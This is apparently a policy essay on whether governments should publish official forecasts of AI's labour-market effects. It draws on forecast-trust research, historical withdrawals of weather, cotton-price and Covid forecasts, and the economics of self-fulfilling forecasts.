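McMahon and Rholes found more evidence that accuracy matters in financial markets. They studied 72 of the Bank of England's quarterly inflation reports from 1997 to 2015. Interest rates on British government bonds moved more in response to a report when the Bank's forecasts had been better than usual for three quarters in a row. After only one good quarter, there was no clear difference. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Hubert compared central banks with private forecasters, while McMahon and Rholes compared one bank with its own past. Investors could follow the Bank's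 forecasts for their signals and still respond more when recent forecasts have been accurate.

BLS doesn't decide how many paralegals law firms employ, so its forecasts would send a much weaker signal of this kind. More of its influence would have to come from accuracy, although its official status and access to data would also help. Public scores might therefore matter more for BLS than for a central bank.

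Whether people heed a forecast also depends on how much they already trust the forecaster. Nghiem reports a survey experiment with 4,000 German households in early 2023, in which the ECB's inflation projections steadied expectations most among people who already trusted the bank and understood finance. If AI forecasts work the same way, the people who most distrust official statistics will be the hardest to persuade with a record of accurate forecasts.

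### False alarms

Tornado warnings offer evidence on how people respond to warnings when the stakes are high. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Roughly three in four warnings in that period were false alarms. With other differences such as tornado strength held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

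The obvious explanation is that people stop taking shelter after too many false alarms. Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not behaviour, so something else about those areas could explain part of the effect. But surveys also show that people in counties with more false alarms respond less to warnings. Those same people don't think they get more false alarms than people elsewhere, so asking people whether errors have damaged their confidence could miss the effect on their behaviour.

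These residents learned from warnings they had lived through, not from a published score. Publishing the false-alarm rate might have made them even less likely to heed warnings. But it might have helped if they had also been told that even a warning with a 25% chance of being right means a far higher risk than on an ordinary day.

A laboratory experiment in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A decision aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. More false alarms made participants less willing to follow the advice. The experiment had 354 participants and the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings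 Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

LeClerc and Joslyn also found that slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, while removing too many led to worse decisions, because an aid that rarely gives a false alarm also misses more freezing nights. Someone forecasting AI's effects would make the same mistake if she stopped warning about unlikely but serious job losses to protect her score. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do this, but newspapers don't use one when they count false alarms.

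### Whether stating the uncertainty helps

Adding the probability of freezing to the advice worked better than reducing the false alarms. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc had found something similar in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), which used the same road-salting task. As the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a predicted temperature grew reluctant to act on it, while people who also saw a probability of freezing were less affected. Most people seem to understand that a night without ice is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave a 30% chance of it.

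Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. A numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate made people see the figure as less certain but hardly reduced their trust in it or its source. Vague wording, such as saying the true number could be higher or lower, reduced trust slightly more. The experiments used estimates of things that had already happened, so people may react differently to ranges around a forecast.

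Rholes and Petersen, in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, found a larger drawback to giving a range. They built a laboratory economy in which participants' expectations helped to determine inflation, and showed some groups a central bank's projection as a single number and others the number with a range. Participants who saw the range made less accurate forecasts, were less sure of them and were less inclined to believe the bank. The single number helped everyone to expect the same thing, which itself made inflation easier to predict. A town deciding whether to salt its roads gets no such benefit from agreement, because the ice doesn't depend on what anyone expects. A college planning its courses is probably more like the town.

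The layout of a forecast can influence people more than its record does. In Beckmann and colleagues' simplest display, which gave a single forecast for the year, people moved about 86% of the way from their own prediction to the professional's. When the display split the year into four quarterly forecasts and showed them only on a graph, they moved about 47% of the way. Under the PREPARE Act, BLS should publish every range, benchmark and score for specialists. But a student would probably learn more from one page on the occupation that interests her, with a sentence on how the last forecasts turned out.

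### Watching a computer get it wrong

An official forecaster might rely on a statistical model or an AI system, and people can judge those especially harshly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict, for example, how well business students would do on their course. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes more accurately. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model or on a person's judgment. In one experiment with about 360 people, roughly two-thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's predictions bet on it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Many bet on a person even after seeing the model predict more accurately than a person did.

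The participants had seen the model's errors one by one, without a summary score. A table of average errors for the model and its human rivals might have made the comparison harder to ignore, but they had enough information to estimate it and still preferred the person. Public scoring could therefore reduce an automated forecast's influence even when it shows that the forecast is the best available.

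In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even by only a little. American states already adjust national employment projections when they make local ones. Letting officials adjust a forecast could keep them using it after a year of poor predictions, though their adjustments might make it less accurate.

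### Officials

Ministers and civil servants may not use scores any better than the public does. In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville ran experiments with officials and aid workers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events. Participants estimated the effects of development programmes, saw research results and then estimated again. They changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise the results were. The results were evaluations of past programmes, not forecasts, but an official who ignores the width of a confidence interval may also ignore the difference between a score based on 15 results and one based on 500.

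A record of accuracy may not be enough to get officials to read a forecast. From 2010, American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market in which thousands of employees with security clearances forecast world events, and the results let the organisers measure accuracy. *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) attributes the market's small effect on the agencies' main work to bureaucratic politics, changes of leadership and too little involvement from policymakers. Those problems have little to do with accuracy, so better scores wouldn't have solved them.

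A bare probability is also hard to use in a briefing. A minister who hears that there is a 35% chance of a coup will ask why, and a market price doesn't include an explanation. The PREPARE Act's prize competition could reward written explanations as well as accurate forecasts, which would give officials something to discuss. States would also consider its employment forecasts when deciding which training to fund, which may give the forecasts more influence than any accuracy score would.

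### One set of results a year

None of these experiments used AI forecasts, and the main difficulty in applying them is that results for AI forecasts would arrive much more slowly. McMahon and Rholes revealed twelve results, one per second. Under the PREPARE Act, one set of two-year results would arrive each year, so twelve sets would take more than a decade, and the bill as written would require only four.

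The first set of results would therefore matter a lot, but it could be very misleading. One surprise about AI could put most outcomes outside the forecast ranges, even if the forecaster was well calibrated. Newspapers would reasonably report that most of the official forecasts had been wrong. If people reacted as they did in the experiments, BLS could lose most of its influence. Its next chance to recover would come a year later, with results that partly reflected the same surprise.

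BLS could reduce this risk by publishing a record from the start. It has projected employment by occupation for decades, so it could apply the new method to old data and show how often the resulting ranges would have contained the actual outcome. Such tests make a forecaster look a little better than she is, because she designs the method knowing what happened, and they provide little evidence of how well she will handle AI. But they would give readers, before the first miss, some idea of how often to expect one.

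Repeated scores would also help some readers more than others. A resident of Oklahoma hears tornado warnings every spring and can learn from experience how seriously to take them, but a student chooses a course only once or twice and may have graduated by the time BLS scores the forecast she used. People who use every edition, such as careers counsellors, college planners and state officials, could learn from the scores. Students would benefit mainly through their advice.

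## Governments that stopped publishing forecasts

Britain dropped its first public weather forecasts because critics thought them unscientific and inaccurate. The US Congress banned official forecasts of cotton prices because it blamed one for a fall in the market. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing forecasts of Covid-19 cases after its own checks showed that they failed when cases surged.

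| Forecast | Began | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British storm warnings | February 1861 | December 1866 | Partly in December 1867, fully in March 1874 |
| British daily weather forecasts | August 1861 | May 1866 | April 1879 |
| US cotton prices | By 1927 | June 1929 | June 2008 |
| US Covid-19 cases | August 2020 | December 2021 | Not by 2024 |

### British weather forecasts

Robert FitzRoy, a naval officer, ran the weather department that the British government had created to collect observations from ships. It was part of the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for merchant shipping. FitzRoy began gathering weather reports from the coast by telegraph, and in February 1861 he sent his first storm warnings to ports, which hoisted cones and drums that sailors could see from the water. In August he added daily forecasts, which gave the expected wind and a word or two on the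 weather for the next two days. Six daily newspapers received them, according to *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (Burton, 1989).

Most sailors valued the warnings. Some scientists objected that FitzRoy worked from experience instead of established laws, and The Times complained about his "uncouth and obscure dialect". Other critics included a group of meteorologists who wanted to sell a daily weather paper and would have had to compete with free forecasts. FitzRoy accused shipowners of caring more about the revenue lost when captains stayed in harbour than about their crews.

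FitzRoy, who was ill, overworked and short of money, killed himself in April 1865. The Board of Trade then set up a committee of three to review his department. The scientist Francis Galton, who had been one of FitzRoy's critics, chaired the committee.

The committee checked the storm warnings against wind records that coastal observers kept for 72 hours after each warning. It scored every station separately, so if FitzRoy warned nine stations on the northeast coast and only one had a gale, the committee counted one warning as right and eight as wrong. Burton rescored some of the warnings as the modern Met Office would, treating all the warnings for a sea area as a single warning that was right if any station in the area recorded a gale.

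| Warnings issued | Correct by Galton's count | Correct by Burton's count |
|---|---|---|
| On three days in 1863 | 84 of 193 (44%) | 28 of 37 (76%) |
| In December 1863 | 236 of 387 (61%) | 68 of 76 (90%) |

Burton considers Galton's count unfair, partly because the observers stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker than at sea. But a fisherman who stayed in Whitby because of a warning would have called it a false alarm if the gale only reached Berwick. Burton's count is generous, since it treats a warning as correct if a gale occurred anywhere along a stretch of coast within three days. In a stormy December, someone who hoisted the signal every morning might have scored well too. Neither count compares FitzRoy's warnings with a simple rule like that, so neither shows how much skill he had at forecasting.

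Galton also argued from probability. He listed the rules of thumb he thought the department relied on, and calculated that a forecast based on three rules, each right 80% of the time, would be right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is correct if the forecast fails whenever any one rule fails. But if the rules are separate signs of the same gale, a forecaster should become more confident when they agree. Suppose the chance of a gale is 50% before the forecaster checks three independent signs, each right 80% of the time. If all three point to a gale, the chance of a gale rises to 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 98%.

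The committee had a better case against the department's data. In 1867, the new head of the weather office inspected the telegraph stations and found thermometers under railway station roofs, one instrument coated in lime, and clerks who guessed the strength of the wind. The committee also thought FitzRoy had neglected the ocean observations that his department existed to collect.

In April 1866 the committee recommended ending the daily forecasts. Its report, which a minister quoted in Parliament, calls storm warnings "too important, too popular" to abandon, although the Met Office writes that the committee wanted to end all forecasting. The last daily forecast came out on 28 May. The government then gave the work to a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, and the society refused to issue warnings until they had a firmer scientific basis. The Board of Trade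 could have continued the warnings itself, but it stopped them on 7 December after giving ports eight days' notice.

### How the warnings came back

Ports, fishing communities and some scientists protested. Colonel William Sykes, a Scottish MP, told the House of Commons in July 1867 that it had received 28 petitions with 1,744 signatures, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He also defended the warnings with the Galton committee's own figures. Over three years, 75% of the warnings had been right about a storm, though only 38% about the wind's direction. The minister replied that people seemed to have discovered the warnings' good qualities only after they had ended. While FitzRoy was issuing them, MPs had joked that they were wrong twice as often as they were right.

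Joseph Baxendell, the secretary of a scientific society in Manchester, attacked the idea that forecasters must wait for a complete theory. Engineers already relied on rules about the strength of metals that nobody could fully explain. He argued that a science that aims to predict improves fastest by comparing its predictions with what happens.

The Royal Society's committee first offered ports telegrams about current weather if they paid half the cost. After a large deputation visited the Board of Trade in May 1867, the government threatened to withdraw the committee's grant unless it took on storm warnings. From December, the weather office told ports about storms already in progress elsewhere. The port hoisted a drum, and sailors who saw it had to read the message at the telegraph office and work out for themselves whether the storm was coming their way.

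This arrangement lasted until March 1874, when the office went back to warning of storms before they arrived. Its head wrote in 1887 that the warnings were based on mainly the same principles as FitzRoy's. Burton suspects that the interruption cost lives. The figures for deaths in British coastal waters are consistent with that, but he accepts that the sample is very small.

The daily forecasts took five years longer to return, probably because they had fewer defenders. Even Sykes had agreed with dropping them. By the late 1870s, the United States was issuing daily forecasts, European meteorologists had strongly favoured the idea in a survey, and The Times was willing to pay for a better service. Forecasts resumed on 1 April 1879, on Galton's initiative.

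The office judged its forecasts much more leniently than Galton had judged FitzRoy's. It counted a daily forecast as successful if more than half of it was right, and by that standard its success rate rose from 75% in 1879 to 83% in 1885. It scored storm warnings by whole stretches of coast and accepted winds below gale force. About 80% of warnings succeeded on those terms, but only 57% would have if the office had required a gale. These figures give little sign that the revived warnings were more accurate than the ones the government had stopped. But scientists now accepted the methods and the public wanted the results.

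### US cotton prices

In September 1927 the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), ended its cotton report by saying that if its crop estimate was right and prices responded to supply as they had in the past, "it is likely that prices will decline the next few months". The bureau had indicated the same thing a month earlier, but Time reported that the September statement caused a near-panic on the cotton exchanges, despite its two conditions.

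Prices did fall, and Congress believed the forecast had caused the drop (Townsend 1987, *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals*). But the bureau may have been right about supply, in which case prices would have fallen anyway, or both explanations may be partly true.

A Senate subcommittee investigated the fall, and its hearings fill over 1,500 pages (Senate Agriculture and Forestry Committee, *Cotton prices*, 1928). In January 1928 a House committee considered a much wider ban, which would have stopped officials from giving opinions on the future prices of cotton, wheat or other crops (U.S. Congress, *Agricultural products. Prohibit crop price predictions by Government officials or employees*, 1928).

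The ban that became law on 15 June 1929 applied only to cotton, prohibiting any prediction of its price in a government publication. An official responsible for such a prediction could face a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Code. The law exempted only members of the new Federal Farm Board carrying out their duties under it.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market* describes a committee of officials that kept forecasting cotton prices every month but didn't publish the results. Farmers could use monthly forecasts from an international cotton body, or less frequent ones from the World Bank and others. USDA continued to publish price forecasts for other crops.

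Townsend compared USDA's unpublished forecasts made since 1964 with futures prices, which traders agree on for later delivery. The forecasts predicted the average price farmers would receive over a season about as accurately as futures prices did, and by late summer they may have been slightly more accurate. He concluded that publishing them would have added little to what traders already knew. This weakens the case for publishing the forecasts, but it also makes a criminal penalty for publishing them seem excessive.

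An attempt to repeal the ban failed in 1978–79. Congress removed it in May 2008, and USDA planned to publish its first cotton price forecast on 10 June, according to the National Cotton Council's *Revision to US Cotton Table in USDA’S June 10 WASDE Report* (2008). The new forecasts were ranges (Cotton Economics and Marketing Conference, 2009). USDA has continued to forecast cotton prices since, and predicts an average farm price of 63 cents a pound for the 2026/27 season (USDA, 2026).

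Publishing may have improved the forecasts. USDA had noticed that its cotton models were making systematic errors, and the USDA Economic Research Service writes that the end of the ban made it more important to review the models. Its researchers developed a new model that took more account of foreign supply. They could have done this while the forecasts were secret, but they were under less pressure to do so.

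### US Covid-19 cases

The CDC began posting forecasts of Covid-19 cases on 6 August 2020. Outside teams predicted weekly new cases up to four weeks ahead, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub took the median of their predictions. Cases rise before deaths do, so a good case forecast would have given hospitals and officials more time to act.

In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the combined forecast's 95% range for COVID-19 cases contained the actual number in fewer than half of the states and territories, even one week ahead. The ranges failed again in later surges. In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, the CDC stopped posting the case forecasts.

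Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), who included CDC staff and many of the forecasters, analysed 9.7 million of these forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They compared each team's forecasts with a baseline that assumed cases would stay at the latest week's level, with a range based on past changes. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, and 11 did so nationally.

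The CDC withdrew a combined forecast that was better on average than assuming no change, both nationally and across states and counties. But its ranges were least reliable when cases were rising or falling fast, which was when people needed it most. The last set of forecasts, in December 2021, had the worst scores of the whole period, and in most places the actual number of cases fell outside the 95% range at every forecast horizon.

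The CDC could have widened the forecasts' ranges instead of withdrawing the forecasts, for example by basing the ranges on past errors. During surges, the baseline did better than most teams only because its ranges were wider. Very wide ranges would have reflected the uncertainty more accurately, but they might not have helped a hospital decide how many beds to prepare.

The CDC's decision to stop publishing applied only to forecasts of Covid-19 cases. Forecasts of deaths had been more accurate, partly because forecasters could use recent case numbers to predict deaths. The CDC also continued to publish forecasts for other diseases, including regular short-term forecasts of hospital admissions during the 2023–24 flu season, as *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* describes. It had not resumed the Covid-19 case forecasts when Lopez and colleagues wrote their review.

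### Which case AI forecasts would resemble

Official AI forecasts would probably fail much as the Covid-19 forecasts did. Ranges based on ordinary years would be accurate while AI changed jobs slowly, then miss badly in the year when AI agents became reliable enough to replace many office workers, which is also when students and ministers would most need the forecasts. Forecasters would discover the failure much later than the CDC did. The CDC saw its ranges fail within about three months of the first posting, while the first results under the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would take two years.

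An AI forecast could still end the way the cotton forecast did. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted a sharp fall in paralegal jobs and applications to paralegal courses then dropped, colleges might blame the forecast. They would find it harder to persuade Congress than the cotton industry did, because applications change slowly and for many reasons, while the cotton exchanges reacted at once. A forecast that moved AI companies' share prices within an hour would be more like the cotton case.

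Scientists could also object, as they did to FitzRoy, that the forecaster has no theory. Much AI forecasting extends a trend, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, without a settled explanation for the trend. Baxendell's answer works well here. If the forecaster publishes her predictions and they beat a sensible benchmark over several years, people have good reason to use them even if nobody fully understands why they work.

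### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before publishing its first forecast, a government could set a rule for when to withdraw its forecasts. The rule would have to specify the scoring method. For example, a rule that FitzRoy's warnings must be right at least half the time would have ended them under Galton's count of the three days in 1863, but not under Burton's.

The rule should also distinguish forecasts that need repair from those that people would be better off without. The CDC's combined forecast failed on calibration but beat its benchmark. If that happened to an employment forecast, the forecaster should first widen her ranges or stop forecasting so far ahead. If she did worse than a simple trend for several years, the government could publish the trend instead.

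One bad year shouldn't be enough reason to stop publishing forecasts, since a single surprise can put most outcomes outside even a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges. The CDC had stronger grounds for stopping because its ranges failed in several separate waves. An AI forecaster might face only one such surprise in a decade, so a bad result should probably lead to an outside review instead of automatic withdrawal.

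A government should judge each forecast separately, as the CDC did when it stopped forecasting cases but kept forecasting flu admissions. Galton's committee similarly distinguished daily forecasts from storm warnings, but Britain lost both because nobody had agreed to run the warnings. An employment ministry might find its two-year forecasts useful but not its eight-year ones. It should decide what students would use instead before it withdraws the eight-year forecasts.

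A government that stops publishing a forecast also needs a way to bring it back. The forecaster could keep making predictions privately and publish them with their scores once the outcomes are known, which would show whether her methods had improved. USDA had decades of private cotton forecasts, but the ban on publishing them had no expiry date, so it stayed in force until Congress removed it. If the ban had lapsed after five years, its supporters would have had to argue for it again.

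None of these rules would have saved the cotton forecast in 1929, because Congress objected to its effect, not its accuracy. A rule based on scores also works only if the scores are available in time. If the PREPARE Act became law in January 2028, a rule requiring three annual sets of results could not take effect until after the duty to forecast had expired.

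## Forecasts that change what they predict

Congress banned official cotton price forecasts because it believed one of them had caused the price drop it predicted. The publication of a *self-affecting forecast* changes the outcome. Some of these forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Others are self-defeating, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers crowd onto it.

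In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and their actions would make it wrong (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

### Allowing for the reaction

A forecaster can sometimes work out how people will react to a forecast and publish a number that will be right after they react. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year, so Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow.

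Suppose an occupation employs 130,000 people, and everyone expects this to continue unless a forecaster persuades them otherwise. Students avoid occupations that they expect to shrink, and employers who can't find recruits buy software instead. Suppose that, as a result, employment in four years will be 60,000 plus 0.4 times the number people expect. Without a published forecast, it will be 60,000 + 0.4 × 130,000 = 112,000. A forecaster who predicted 112,000 would be right if she kept the forecast to herself, but if she published it and everyone believed her, employment would be about 105,000.

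| Published forecast (thousands) | Employment that follows | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 | 30 too high |
| 112 | 104.8 | 7.2 too high |
| 100 | 100 | None |
| 50 | 80 | 30 too low |

The correct public forecast, *p*, has to satisfy p = 60 + 0.4p, which gives 100.

There is often a forecast that stays correct after people react to it, and a square graph shows why. The possible forecasts run along the bottom and the possible outcomes run up the side, on the same scale, so a forecast is correct where the outcome lies on the diagonal. A line plots the outcome that each forecast would produce. If the line runs from the left edge to the right edge without breaking or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. This is guaranteed if the outcome has limits, as employment does, and people's reactions are continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes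 the outcome jump.

Governments can easily create jumps in how outcomes respond to a forecast. For example, a law might pay for a rescue programme whenever the forecast is below 100,000 jobs. If any forecast below 100,000 would trigger the programme and lead to 110,000 jobs, and any other forecast would lead to 90,000, no published number could be right. A programme that grew gradually as the forecast fell would avoid this.

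Economists disagree about how often the 1954 result applies. Grunberg argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct prediction. But Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a correct prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Other critics doubt that people's real reactions to forecasts are continuous, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023).

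*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even when a small change in a forecast causes a large change in how people react, a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, if she may choose between forecasts at random. In the rescue example, she could publish 99,000 about half the time and 100,000 the rest of the time. Employment would average about 100,000, but every forecast would miss by at least 10,000. Perdomo notes that forecasts can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in them.

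### What the forecaster has to know

Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find the correct number directly, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction to her forecast, including how far people will believe her. In the first example, if people move only halfway from 130,000 towards her forecast, employment will be 86,000 + 0.2p, where p is her forecast. The correct forecast is then 107,500, and if she publishes 100,000 she will be 6,000 too low. A year of poor forecasts could reduce people's trust in her and so change the correct forecast, even if nothing about AI changes.

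She could instead learn by trial and error, using each outcome as her next forecast. If she starts at 150,000, her next forecasts are 120,000, 108,000 and about 103,000. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of repeated correction settles on a stable forecast if, among other conditions, people don't react too strongly. In a simple case like this one, each extra 1,000 jobs in the forecast must change the outcome by less than 1,000. If each extra 1,000 reduced employment by 1,500, an initial error would grow by half with every correction.

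The proof also assumes that people react the same way each time, which might not hold over the two years between a forecast and its first results under the AI Workforce PREPARE Act.

In some situations, almost any forecast can come true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, her forecast determines what people do, so she can make a correct public prediction even where she couldn't have made a correct private one. With enough hermits, a correct private prediction is all she needs to make a correct public one, and she doesn't have to know how far people believe her.

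### Students and training money

Students will probably respond in different ways to a forecast that an occupation will shrink. Some will avoid it because others are leaving it, and some may see an opportunity. If many leave, the number of jobs may fall as predicted, but the few who train for it anyway may find work easily. The forecast can therefore help cause the fall in jobs it predicts, yet become poor career advice because so many students follow it.

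Farm markets have a similar problem, which economists call the *cobweb*. Farmers plant a lot after a year of high prices, the large harvest pushes prices down, and they then plant too little. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's work to such a market, in which price swings shrink until the market settles if public forecasts are perfect, but it never settles if they are imperfect. Although a degree takes longer than a harvest, if students respond to a slightly wrong forecast every year, the supply of graduates could likewise keep swinging between shortage and glut.

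The PREPARE Act would also connect its forecasts to federal training money through states' lists of in-demand occupations. Section 401 of the U.S. Senate bill would go further by having the Secretary of Labor report on how to use the forecasts to choose who receives training grants and to measure the results. Rogers warned senators that an error in a federal forecast "becomes a misallocated training dollar" and a missed opportunity for a worker.

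The link could also hide the forecast's error. In the first example, the occupation would have employed 112,000 people without a forecast. If the government publishes a forecast of 100,000, states may drop the course from their lists, fewer people train, and employment falls to 100,000. The forecast then matches actual employment, and nobody sees that employment would otherwise have been 12,000 higher. Whether this is a loss depends on what the students did instead, since those who trained for better-paid work may have gained.

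The real effect would probably be smaller, because states have their own data and would only have to "consider" the forecasts. But states could use the forecasts for about two years before anyone knew how accurate they were. During that time, it would be safer to reduce funding for a course gradually than to cut it off because of one forecast.

### Paying too much attention to a public forecast

A public forecast can also do harm by drawing people away from their own better information. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to act according to the true state of the economy but also like everyone else. An accounting firm, for example, wants the AI software that will work best, but also software that its clients will use. Each person has a private estimate of the truth, and everyone sees the same public estimate.

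The public estimate is also a clue to what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. The weight is

α ÷ (α + (1 − r)β),

where *α* is the precision of the public estimate, *β* is the precision of each private one, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching each other. Precision is one divided by the average squared error. Someone who cared only about the truth would use a weight of α ÷ (α + β).

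Everyone in the model behaves rationally. One person's gain from matching the crowd is another's loss, so society's welfare depends only on how close people get to the truth. A wrong public estimate pulls everyone in the same wrong direction. The table shows the average squared error when *r* is 0.75, scaled to equal 1 when there is no public estimate.

| Precision of the public estimate, relative to a private one | Most accurate weight | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
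|---|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| One-eighth | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| One-quarter | 20% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Half | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Double | 67% | 89% | 0.41 |

Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports openness, though many readers had taken the paper as a warning against it. When *r* is 0.75, making an existing public estimate slightly more precise lowers welfare only if private information is more than eight times as precise as that estimate. For any other value of *r*, the ratio has to be even higher. If people care about the truth at least as much as about matching each other, a more precise public estimate always raises welfare.

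The factor of eight doesn't apply to a government that doesn't yet publish a forecast. Publishing lowers welfare, compared with having no public estimate, if the forecast's precision is below (2*r* − 1) times that of private information. When *r* is 0.75, publishing does harm if private information is more than twice as precise as the forecast. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their published reply but pointed out that the required precision can be quite high when people care mostly about matching each other. It is always lower than the precision of private information, so a public forecast that is at least as precise as people's own estimates always helps. Svensson's answer to the comparison with no public estimate is that people always have some public information already.

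Which side of the line people fall on depends on the subject. Precision is based on squared errors, so a forecast that is twice as precise has typical errors about 30% smaller, and one that is eight times as precise has errors about 65% smaller. AI companies could plausibly have that kind of advantage in forecasting what their own systems will do in the next few months, since they test models before outsiders see them. They have no obvious advantage in forecasting how many bookkeepers American firms will employ in 2031.

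Ordinary firms would probably benefit from an official forecast, because they know their own plans but not much about how AI will develop or what other employers will do. Rogers told senators that Indiana businesses ask her centre for competitive intelligence, and that even the centre doesn't know how employers are implementing AI. An official forecast would have to be very poor to leave these firms worse informed than they are now. If AI companies do know much more about capabilities than officials, officials have good reason to get the companies' data before publishing a capability forecast.

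Morris and colleagues also worry that a central bank that has shaped everyone's beliefs may find only its own views when it looks to the economy for information. Someone forecasting AI's effects would have the same problem if she surveyed employers about their hiring plans and they had based those plans on her last forecast. She should ask employers what they have already done as well as what they expect.

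James and Lawler (2007) changed the model so that the central bank can act on its information as well as publish it, and found that publishing is then always undesirable. Their result is less relevant to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which can't change how many bookkeepers firms employ in response to its own forecast.

### Forecasts that move the budget

A productivity forecast can affect the economy through a government's fiscal rules. Before the November 2025 Budget, several economists urged the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to lower its forecast. *Navigating in the fog*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, argued that lowering it would itself cause damaging tax rises or spending cuts, and slower growth.

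IPPR estimated that each cut of 0.1 percentage points in forecast annual productivity growth would worsen the budget balance in 2029-30 by £8.7 billion. To offset a half-point cut, the government would have needed about £44 billion, comparable to the emergency budget of 2010. IPPR thought the evidence was too weak to justify a decision with such large effects, partly because statisticians had typically revised annual productivity growth by about 0.6 points within three years.

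The OBR then cut the forecast by 0.3 points, worth about £26 billion by IPPR's rule of thumb. The later upward revision to past growth in output per hour gives some support to IPPR's doubts about the data.

The eurozone after the financial crisis may be an example of the same mechanism. In Kuang and Mitra's (2025) model, the recession made policymakers too pessimistic about how much the economy could produce. They cut spending, which deepened the recession and seemed to confirm their pessimism. In the model, eurozone GDP would have been 4.5% higher in 2012 without this mistake. VoxEU's *Europe's fiscal policy doom loop* calls the process "self-fulfilling pessimism". The 4.5% figure depends on the model, though, and Britain in 2025 wasn't in a comparable slump.

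Keeping a forecast too high can also cause harm. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2022) examines growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The officials who lead the IMF's work on each country differ in how optimistic they are, and the IMF assigns them to countries partly at random, so the effect of their optimism can be separated from a country's other circumstances. Overly optimistic forecasts led to contractions a few years later, apparently because governments and the private sector took on too much debt.

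This is better evidence of cause and effect than a model of one crisis, and it weakens the case for keeping a forecast optimistic to protect growth. An official forecast of an AI boom could encourage borrowing that leaves the economy weaker if the boom comes late. If a rule forces a sudden change in taxes when the forecast changes slightly, the government should change the rule and let the forecaster publish what she believes.

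### Could official forecasts speed up an AI race?

An official forecast of rapid AI progress might make companies or countries hurry. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for an AI forecasting platform, warns that a widely trusted gloomy forecast could trigger panic and short-sighted resource grabs that help make it true.

For example, suppose two companies are each deciding whether to delay a new model for more safety testing. Waiting is worth 10 points to a company if its rival also waits and nothing if the rival doesn't. Going ahead is worth 6 points whatever the rival does. A company will therefore wait if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to wait. An official forecast then convinces both companies that the next models will be more valuable than they thought, which raises the value of going ahead to 8 points. Now each company will wait only if it thinks the other is more than 80%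 likely to wait. If each puts that chance at 70%, both would have waited before the forecast, but now both will go ahead and get 8 points instead of 10.

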